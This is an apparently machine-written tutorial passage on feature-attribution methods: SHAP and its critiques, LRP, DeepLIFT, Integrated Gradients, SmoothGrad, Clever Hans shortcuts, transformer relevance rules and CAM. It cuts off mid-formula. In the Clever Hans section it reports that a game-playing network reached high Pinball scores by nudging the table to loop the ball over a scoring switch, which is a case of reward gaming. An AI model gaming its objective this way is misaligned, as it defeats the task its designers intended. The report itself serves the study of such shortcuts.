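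Deep SHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. It calculates Shapley values for simple components, such as a single activation function, and combines them by working backwards through the layers, as DeepLIFT does. The result is approximate because the method assumes the input features are independent and treats the network as linear.

### The meaning of a missing feature

Most models can't run with a blank input, so SHAP has to fill in the missing features. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, meaning the model's average output over cases that share the known feature values. This is hard to estimate, so Kernel SHAP draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. Researchers call the resulting average an interventional or marginal expectation. The two definitions agree when features are independent but can differ greatly when they are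 correlated.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) showed the difference with a removal company's hiring model. 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. None are women who lift well. The model ignores lifting ability and gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0. The average score is 0.9, so a man who lifts well scores 0.1 above average, and this 0.1 is divided between the two features, sex and lifting ability.

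Under the conditional definition, learning that the applicant is male raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. Learning only that the applicant lifts well does the same, because all the good lifters are men. Whichever fact comes first adds 0.1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.05. Under the interventional definition, knowing that the applicant lifts well doesn't affect which sex the method fills in, so the expected score stays at 0.9. Lifting gets zero, and being male gets the full 0.1.

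The table shows Merrick and Taly's results for this model and for another that accepts only men who lift well. It also includes two other ways to fill in missing features.

| How missing features are filled in | Men only: male | Men only: lifting | Men who lift: male | Men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional (SHAP as first defined) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Interventional (Kernel SHAP) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
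| Each feature drawn separately (Quantitative Input Influence) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All values equally likely (Štrumbelj and Kononenko) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model that accepts only men who lift well treats its two inputs identically, but only the method in the last row gives them equal credit. The other methods give more to lifting because the applicants include fewer good lifters than men. However, treating all values as equally likely can fill the sample with unrealistic cases that hide how the model behaves on ordinary ones.

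The main argument for the interventional definition is that it describes what the model's formula uses. In the hiring example, conditional values would mislead someone checking for discrimination, because they make a model that selects only by sex appear to rely just as much on lifting. Sundararajan and Najmi argued in 2020 that a feature the model doesn't use should get zero. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, only the interventional version guarantees this. Game theory has a similar rule for players who add nothing to v, but under the conditional definition an unused feature can change v. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued on causal grounds, also in 2020, that replacing an input is an intervention on the number that enters the computer, so correlations in the outside world shouldn't affect the result.

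Conditional values have the advantage of using only realistic inputs. Interventional sampling, like LIME's, can create impossible cases, such as one person's weight with another's body mass index. Conditional values can also reveal indirect dependence. If a lender's model uses addresses that are correlated with ethnicity, an auditor may want ethnicity to receive some credit even though the model doesn't use it directly. In other settings, this property can be misleading. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that didn't use body mass index, yet body mass index ranked as important under conditional values because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

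Conditional values are also harder to compute. Chen and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain nobody else who is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the method has to group similar people or train another model. Both approaches introduce error that is hard to measure on real data.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the question. Interventional values suit someone debugging a model's formula, and conditional values suit someone asking what information its predictions carry. A user therefore has to know which kind the software computed. The most widely used SHAP packages compute interventional values, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

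Users also have to choose the background cases. Chen and colleagues give an example in which every missing feature is set to zero. Being male then gets an attribution of zero if men are coded as 0, but −10 if they are coded as 1, although the model and the person are the same. Merrick and Taly suggest choosing the comparison deliberately, since an attribution explains why a prediction differs from some reference. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might learn more from a comparison with successful applicants than with the whole population.

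Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that these choices are a weakness of Shapley values, and gave examples in which dependencies between features distort the attributions. Chen and colleagues replied that the problem affects many explanation methods, and that even linear regression divides weight among correlated features somewhat arbitrarily. This is a fair defence of SHAP against its rivals, but SHAP's attributions still depend on the choices.

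### Irrelevant features with high scores

A different objection applies even when features are independent and the calculation is exact. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, analysed a decision tree with four binary features. The tree returns 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and returns 0 otherwise.

When all four features are 0, the tree returns 0. The zeros in features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee this, whatever the value of feature 1, and changing any one of them changes the answer. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. By this definition, feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value of 0.172 is the largest in absolute terms, since the other three features have −0.120 each.

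This happens because v measures the average output. The tree can return 1 only if feature 1 is 0, so learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value correctly reflects this change, but the change is irrelevant to which features guarantee the answer.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature came first. For individual inputs, the rates are about 10% and 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for functions with any number of such features. Neither result shows how often this happens in models trained on real data, because those models are not a random selection of functions.

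*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a simpler example with two features. The model returns 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, it returns −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. For an input with both features at 1, feature 1 determines the output by itself. But learning its value raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if it is learned first, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is learned after feature 2. These changes cancel, so feature 1 gets zero and feature 2 gets 0.25.

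By then, the critics had shifted their blame from the Shapley value itself to the use of average output for v, and they proposed a replacement based on logical explanations. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also keeps Shapley's formula and changes v. Criticism of existing practice has continued, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites Shapley values as a prime example of methods that provably lack rigour.

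The examples show that a feature with a score of zero can still be important, and that SHAP is the wrong tool for finding out which facts are enough to secure a decision. An anchor comes closer to identifying those facts. The examples don't refute SHAP as a way to divide up a change in average output.

### What attributions reveal about a model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves a more general limit. It covers SHAP and other methods whose attributions are linear and add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Linear means that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's attributions. If the model could be any of a sufficiently rich class, a user who relies on these attributions may do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise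 the output.

The sickness score helps show why. Suppose a different score adds 1 for each symptom. A patient with both symptoms again scores 2, and each symptom again gets 1. But curing the fever would lower this score to 1, whereas it would raise the original score to 5. The user can't tell from the attributions which score produced them. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that users first decide what they want to know and then test it directly, for example by changing the feature and running the model again.

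In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) asked whether a user learns anything from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that would otherwise be possible. They proved that interventional SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth.

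The proof uses the fact that the SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can put each of the other cases in a sample into a tiny leaf that contains no such inputs. It can then make any predictions for those cases without changing the SHAP values. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves to do this, so SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the depth is limited. Trees used in practice usually have limited depth, so the theorem doesn't make SHAP useless for them. But Günther and colleagues use a weak definition of "informative", and an explanation that meets it may still give the user very little information.

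All these results concern honest explanations, but Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model's owner can manipulate perturbation-based explanations, including those from LIME and Kernel SHAP.

### Differences between runs and what to report

SHAP values can vary from run to run because the software usually samples the background cases and, when there are many features, the groups as well. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German credit data. A neural network confidently predicted a bad outcome for an applicant. One run of SHAP listed the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the three main reasons. Another run on the same network and applicant listed savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

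Hwang and colleagues measured how common such changes were on four datasets, using five samples of 100 background cases each. With the same type of network and randomly chosen background cases, the leading feature kept first place in about 96% to 97% of runs on the two smaller datasets. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. That dataset has only ten features, and the software could run enough evaluations to cover every group, so the differences probably came from the choice of background cases. A more efficient method of selecting them reduced the figure to 32.0%.

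The attributions changed little, but the rankings shifted because several features had similar attributions, so a small change could reorder them. Someone who receives only the top three reasons, as a rejected borrower might, could therefore see a completely different explanation even though the sizes of the attributions may look stable. Rankings could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

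A common remedy is to summarise the background data as a few typical cases with k-means clustering. This made runs agree much more often. But on the borrower data, it gave values about three to eight times further from those computed with the full training data than random samples did. Hwang and colleagues point out that summarising the background changes the quantity being estimated, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the values are right. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the rankings vary.

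In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Under the checklist, researchers report which output they explained, what counted as a feature, which background data they used and how they handled missing features, along with the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of uncertainty. For tree models, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional Tree SHAP by default, with a discussion of conditional values when features are meaningfully linked, such as two functionally related columns.

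## Tracing a network's output back to its inputs: gradients and relevance

LIME and Kernel SHAP run a model many times on altered inputs. If the model is a neural network and its weights are available, a single backward pass can attribute the output to every input. The simplest method of this kind is the input gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues drew as a saliency map. Later methods change how the signal travels back through the layers, or average the gradients from several inputs.

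### Where the plain gradient fails

The input gradient can be zero even when the input is responsible for the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a tiny network:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A gradient can be 0 even when the input has changed the output, a problem called saturation. For example, a function's output might be 0 at x = 0, rise to 1 at x = 1 and then stay there. If the input is 2 and the baseline, the reference input that represents the absence of information, is 0, the output has risen by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0 because the function is flat there.

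Hiding features one at a time doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a similar network that adds two inputs before it saturates. If both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, as in the "1 OR 1" example, and both gradients are zero.

Even without saturation, a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ from how much that input contributed. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second,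 the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions, a method called gradient × input.

In a non-linear network, gradient × input can jump when an input changes only slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues considered a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), where −10 is the bias, a constant added to the unit's weighted sum. As x rises from just below 10 to just above it, the output barely rises above zero, but the credit that gradient × input assigns to x jumps from zero to slightly more than 10.

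### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units feeding into it, and continues down to the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues called these shares relevance in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Their conservation rule requires the relevance in each layer to add up to the class score.

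Many divisions satisfy the rule. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, pointed out that giving every pixel an equal share would conserve relevance, and so would giving everything to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues' basic formula therefore divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to what its inputs contributed:

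Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight connecting it to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k. Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1. The contributions add up to 2, so their shares are 3/2 and −1/2, and the neuron passes back relevances of 3 and −1. If its relevance were 4, it would pass back 6 and −2.

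The formula becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99, the sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 2 turns into 600 and −598. Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, so some relevance disappears at each layer. The αβ-rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

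Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · (α · zᵢₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ + β · zᵢₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻), with α + β = 1

where zᵢₖ⁺ and zᵢₖ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of neuron i's contribution, and zₖ⁺ and zₖ⁻ are the totals of those parts over all inputs to neuron k. The table applies the rules to the neuron with relevance 2.

| Rule | Passed to the input contributing 3 | Passed to the input contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 3 | −1 | 2 |
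| ε-rule, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A user can make negative evidence more prominent or remove it entirely by choosing α and β, without changing the network. A neuron's bias can absorb relevance, in which case the inputs' shares no longer add up to the score.

Montavon and colleagues tried to better justify the choice of rule with deep Taylor decomposition. They started from a root point, an input close to the original for which the class score is zero. In their illustration, the root point for a photograph of a building is the same photograph with the building blurred. Each pixel's relevance is the gradient at the root point multiplied by the difference between the two images. Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so they applied the idea to one neuron at a time. The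 resulting rules resemble the ε-rule and the αβ-rule with particular settings. The derivation assumes that no pixel counts as evidence against the class, but Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption failed in the tasks they tested.

LRP doesn't require differentiable functions, so Bach and colleagues could also apply it to older image classifiers that count local visual patterns. For these models, blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, while the tail consistently counted against it. A cat detector responded to wood and plaster that resembled fur. For a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy, the maps showed that empty space could also be evidence. For example, a gap at the top left of a vertical stroke supports "1", because a bar there would make the digit a "7".

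### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains how a network's output differs from its output for a baseline input, which it calls the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues run the network on the reference and record every neuron's activation, then run it on the actual input and work backwards through the differences. At each non-linear unit, they replace the derivative with a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do.

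For the saturated network, the reference is 0 and the input is 2. The value 1 − x falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2. The minus signs before x and before the ReLU cancel, so the multiplier for the whole network is also 1/2. Multiplying it by the change in x gives 1/2 × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

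This procedure, the Rescale rule, can still give no credit to one of two inputs that jointly determine the output. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU outputs zero for both the inputs and the reference, so its multiplier is zero and the first input gets all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, considers the positive and negative changes reaching the ReLU separately. It averages the effect of each change when it comes first and when it comes second, which is a small Shapley calculation inside the unit. Each input then gets a credit of 1/2.

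Shrikumar and colleagues tested the methods on a digit classifier by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel chose the most effective pixels. They also trained a network to detect binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, in simulated DNA, and one of its tasks was to recognise sequences containing both patterns. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern no positive credit for this task. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected these errors, but using it in every layer made the attributions noisier. The DNA test is informative because the patterns were known in advance, but the simulation was simple and DeepLIFT's inventors designed both tests.

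An input's relevance also depends on which output is being explained. Shrikumar and colleagues preferred to explain the score before the final function converts it into a probability. Suppose the score is the sum of two inputs. With inputs of 50 and 0, the first gets credit for the full rise in probability from 0.5 to almost 1. With inputs of 100 and 100, each gets credit for only half of that rise, even though the first input now contributes twice as much to the score.

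### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up ordinary gradients on the way from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from baseline x′ to input x, averages the gradient for each feature along the line, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the saturated network, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

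The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues called completeness. Over a very short step along the line from x′ to x, the output changes by the sum, over all features, of each gradient times the change in that feature. Adding up the steps gives the total change. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to check the total and use more steps if it was too far off. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly non-linear.

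They chose this approach because they couldn't find an experiment that would separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. They therefore stated the properties they wanted:

- Sensitivity means that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
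- Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry means that two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal attributions.

The plain gradient lacks sensitivity. DeepLIFT and LRP lack implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed with two networks:

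f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always produce the same output, which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs of f, but 2 and −1 to the inputs of g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The Rescale rule's inconsistency is a serious defect if the user wants to know how the output depends on the inputs, because retraining could change the explanation without changing any prediction. It matters less to someone studying the steps a particular network carries out.

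Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind with the properties they wanted, but later researchers found counterexamples to parts of the argument. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved that the method is unique under revised sets of assumptions. One added assumption is that no feature gets a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. They also noted that the method is sometimes undefined, as it is for max(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), because the derivatives don't exist where x₁ = x₂, which holds along the whole line between those points.

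The method exposed several problems in real networks. A network that classified questions by answer type treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This revealed a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms and pairs of atoms.

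### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, also satisfy the four properties, but they treat interactions differently from Integrated Gradients. For the same function, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the line from baseline to input passes through points such as (0.5, 1.5), where x₁ is smaller than x₂. The gradient along this line is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0).

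For the Shapley values, each feature switches directly from its baseline value to its actual value. The first switch leaves the minimum at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each feature gets 1/2.

Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. The result (1, 0) identifies x₁ as the limiting factor, since raising x₂ further would not increase the output. But it does not show that returning x₂ to zero would reduce the output to zero. The result (1/2, 1/2) shows that the output needs both features, but not which one limits it.

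For images, Integrated Gradients takes less computation than Shapley values. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, and a Shapley calculation needs 10,000 runs of the network to add them one at a time in a single order. Shapley calculations also use unrealistic mixtures of the input and the baseline. Integrated Gradients uses points on a straight line between the two, which are smoother. But for a photograph and a black baseline, these points are darkened copies of the photograph, which the network may not have seen in training either.

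### The choice of baseline

Every attribution from DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. In the saturated network, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 reduces the attribution of an input of 2 from 1 to 0, because the output is already 1 at the new baseline. Both attributions are correct, since each measures the change in output from its own baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content, such as a black image. The second condition matters because tiny, deliberate changes to another picture could reduce its score for "elephant" to zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect those changes. An image of random noise could also serve as a baseline, though a black image tends to show edges more cleanly.

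Both methods multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues pointed out in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised the ball correctly.

Words have no obvious equivalent of a black image. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues used a list of zeros as the reference. No real word has this embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words small values, so they considered zeros a reasonable way to represent no information. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the average frequency of each letter, or shuffled the sequence several times and averaged the results. They advised users to decide what they want to measure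 differences against, and sometimes to use several references.

### Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), produces sharper pictures by passing a signal back through a ReLU only if the signal is positive and the unit's input was positive when the network made its prediction. Ordinary gradients use only the condition on the input, and Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network uses only the condition on the signal.

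Guided backpropagation removes every negative signal at a ReLU, so the map can omit evidence against a class. It also doesn't solve saturation, since a ReLU that was off still blocks the signal. Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave the sharpest maps on some photographs but often failed when the background was uniform. It was also the weakest of the methods they compared at separating two objects in the same picture. Later tests that randomised networks' weights gave more reason to distrust its sharp outlines.

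SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the gradient map, n is the number of copies, and the noise comes from a normal distribution. Smilkov and colleagues got the best results when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The procedure can also smooth other maps, including those from Integrated Gradients.

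"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" attributes the noise in gradient maps to gradients that fluctuate over tiny changes in the input. In one test, the input was gradually changed from one image to another that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed substantially. Averaging the gradient over nearby images should therefore be more informative than using its value at a single image.

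Smilkov and colleagues supported SmoothGrad by inspecting a random sample of 200 images, on which it gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. This shows that SmoothGrad's maps are easier to read, but not that they are more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels in the plain gradient's maps might be central to the network's decision.

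Display settings also affected what people saw. A few extreme pixels could make the rest of a map almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile. Ignoring the sign of the gradient gave clearer maps for photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, but the sign carried useful information for white digits on black.

### When the methods agree

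Ancona and colleagues showed that four of these methods do nearly the same calculation. For each path from input to output, the method multiplies the weights together with a factor for every non-linear unit. It then adds up the products for all paths and multiplies the sum by the input or by the input's difference from the baseline. In the table, z is the value entering a non-linear unit φ, and a bar marks values for the baseline.

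| Method | Factor at each non-linear unit | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | φ′(z) | x |
| LRP with the ε-rule | φ(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | (φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x̄ |
| Integrated Gradients | φ′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the line | x − x̄ |

For a ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the derivative, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. LRP with the ε-rule therefore gives the same result as gradient × input in any network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs, provided that ε is negligible and the rule assigns biases their share of relevance. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first DeepLIFT paper, had already shown this equivalence.

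The equivalence means that this form of LRP is also vulnerable to saturation, although Sundararajan and colleagues had listed LRP among the methods that avoid it. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with an input of 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and x receives none.

LRP with the ε-rule matches DeepLIFT's Rescale rule if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and every non-linear unit outputs 0 for an input of 0. All four methods agree if the network is linear and the baseline is zero. Ancona and colleagues found that a shallow network for classifying film reviews was nearly linear and treated each word almost independently.

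In tests, DeepLIFT usually gave results similar to those of Integrated Gradients, so it can serve as a faster approximation. The two diverged in recurrent networks, which process text word by word and multiply internal signals together. In these networks, DeepLIFT's attributions no longer added up to the change in output. LRP with the ε-rule failed with sigmoid units. These units output 0.5 for an input of 0, so the factor φ(z)/z becomes very large near zero and a few features receive most of the relevance.

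Ancona and colleagues tested what each method measures by setting random groups of features to zero and comparing the change in output with the sum of the group's attributions. Removing features one at a time best predicted the change for very small groups, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better for large ones. Finding the most influential single pixel may therefore require a different method from explaining the combined effect of a region. No method in the comparison can be right for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't express interactions. On Inception V3, a large image network, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

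### Clever Hans classifiers

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. Machine-learning researchers adopted the name for models that solve a task using an unintended cue, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes. The best-known examples come from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019).

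Two classifiers compared on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, both recognised horses accurately. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but maps for the Fisher vector classifier concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

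Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The maps suggested where to look, but the edits are stronger evidence because they show directly that the tag influenced the classifier. This shortcut came from a public dataset and had escaped notice, whereas the flaw in LIME's snow-detecting wolf classifier had been planted by the researchers.

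Nobody can inspect thousands of maps by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes an LRP map for each image, shrinks the maps to a common size and clusters similar ones for a person to examine. Using SpRAy, they found that the Fisher vector classifier had four strategies for recognizing horses: detecting a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag on an upright photograph, or a tag on a wide one.

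SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square pictures, so the software padded their edges. Aeroplane photographs usually have plain blue sky at their borders, which gave the padding a recognisable pattern that the network used as evidence for an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. A person must still judge which strategies are acceptable, and SpRAy can find only cues that leave a recurring pattern in the maps.

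In the Atari game Pinball, a network scored well above human level, but its relevance maps did not highlight the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. On a real table, this nudging would trigger a tilt and end the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the maps showed the network developing a more ordinary strategy during training. Relevance moved to the ball and paddle, then to the corners, where the network had learned to dig tunnels through the wall.

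### Relevance in language models

Modern language models are transformers, networks that combine information from different words through attention. Attention takes a weighted average of the words' representations, using weights computed from the same words. Attention thus multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which the original relevance rules don't handle well. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, the product is 3, but gradient × input assigns 3 to each factor, for a total of 6. A rule can restore conservation by treating the weight as a constant or by splitting the 3 between the weight and the value, and these choices produce different explanations.

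*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers to measure how much each attention head, one of several attention units working in parallel, contributed to the output. It traced relevance back only to the layer containing the heads, not to the input words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers that did explain the input applied LRP rules only within the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of a transformer.

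In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues published relevance rules designed for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of them to study forecasting models, multiplying the input by a modified gradient computed in one backward pass. The size of each input's relevance is then averaged over many cases to give a global measure of importance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a method meant to avoid writing new code for every architecture. It follows the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, and passes relevance back through each operation in turn.

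The right LRP rules for transformers remain unsettled. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions left out the relevance of word positions, which a transformer represents separately from the words. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP disagrees with the effect of removing one part of the input at a time. Because of these disagreements, users can't treat a relevance score as the effect of deleting a word. The disagreements don't by themselves prove LRP wrong, since one-at-a-time removal fails on "1 OR 1", where removing either input leaves the output unchanged.

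Researchers also use backward passes to find which internal components of a language model matter for a task. The direct test, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on a different prompt and measures the change in output. Testing every component this way takes many runs, so attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each component's difference in activation by its gradient.

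This shortcut brings back the saturation problem. If the output depends on a component's activation x as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), replacing an activation of 2 with 0 would lower the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero. Relevance patching therefore replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. This helps only if the LRP rules are not equivalent to gradient × input, as the ε-rule is on a network of ReLUs, where it would give the same zero. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes another efficient way to attribute outputs to internal components.

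## Finding the image regions that matter: Grad-CAM and masking

Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM highlight whole regions of an image instead of the scattered pixels typical of gradient maps. They use the network's last convolutional layer, whose feature maps respond to parts of objects and preserve their locations. Masking methods find the important regions by hiding parts of the image and measuring the change in the network's score, as Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square.

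### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks whose final layers have a particular form. After the last convolutional layer, a step called global average pooling reduces each feature map to one number, its average activation. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these numbers. If fₖ(p) is the activation of feature map k at position p, and wₖ is that map's weight for the class, the score is, apart from a constant factor,

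S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ fₖ(p) = Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

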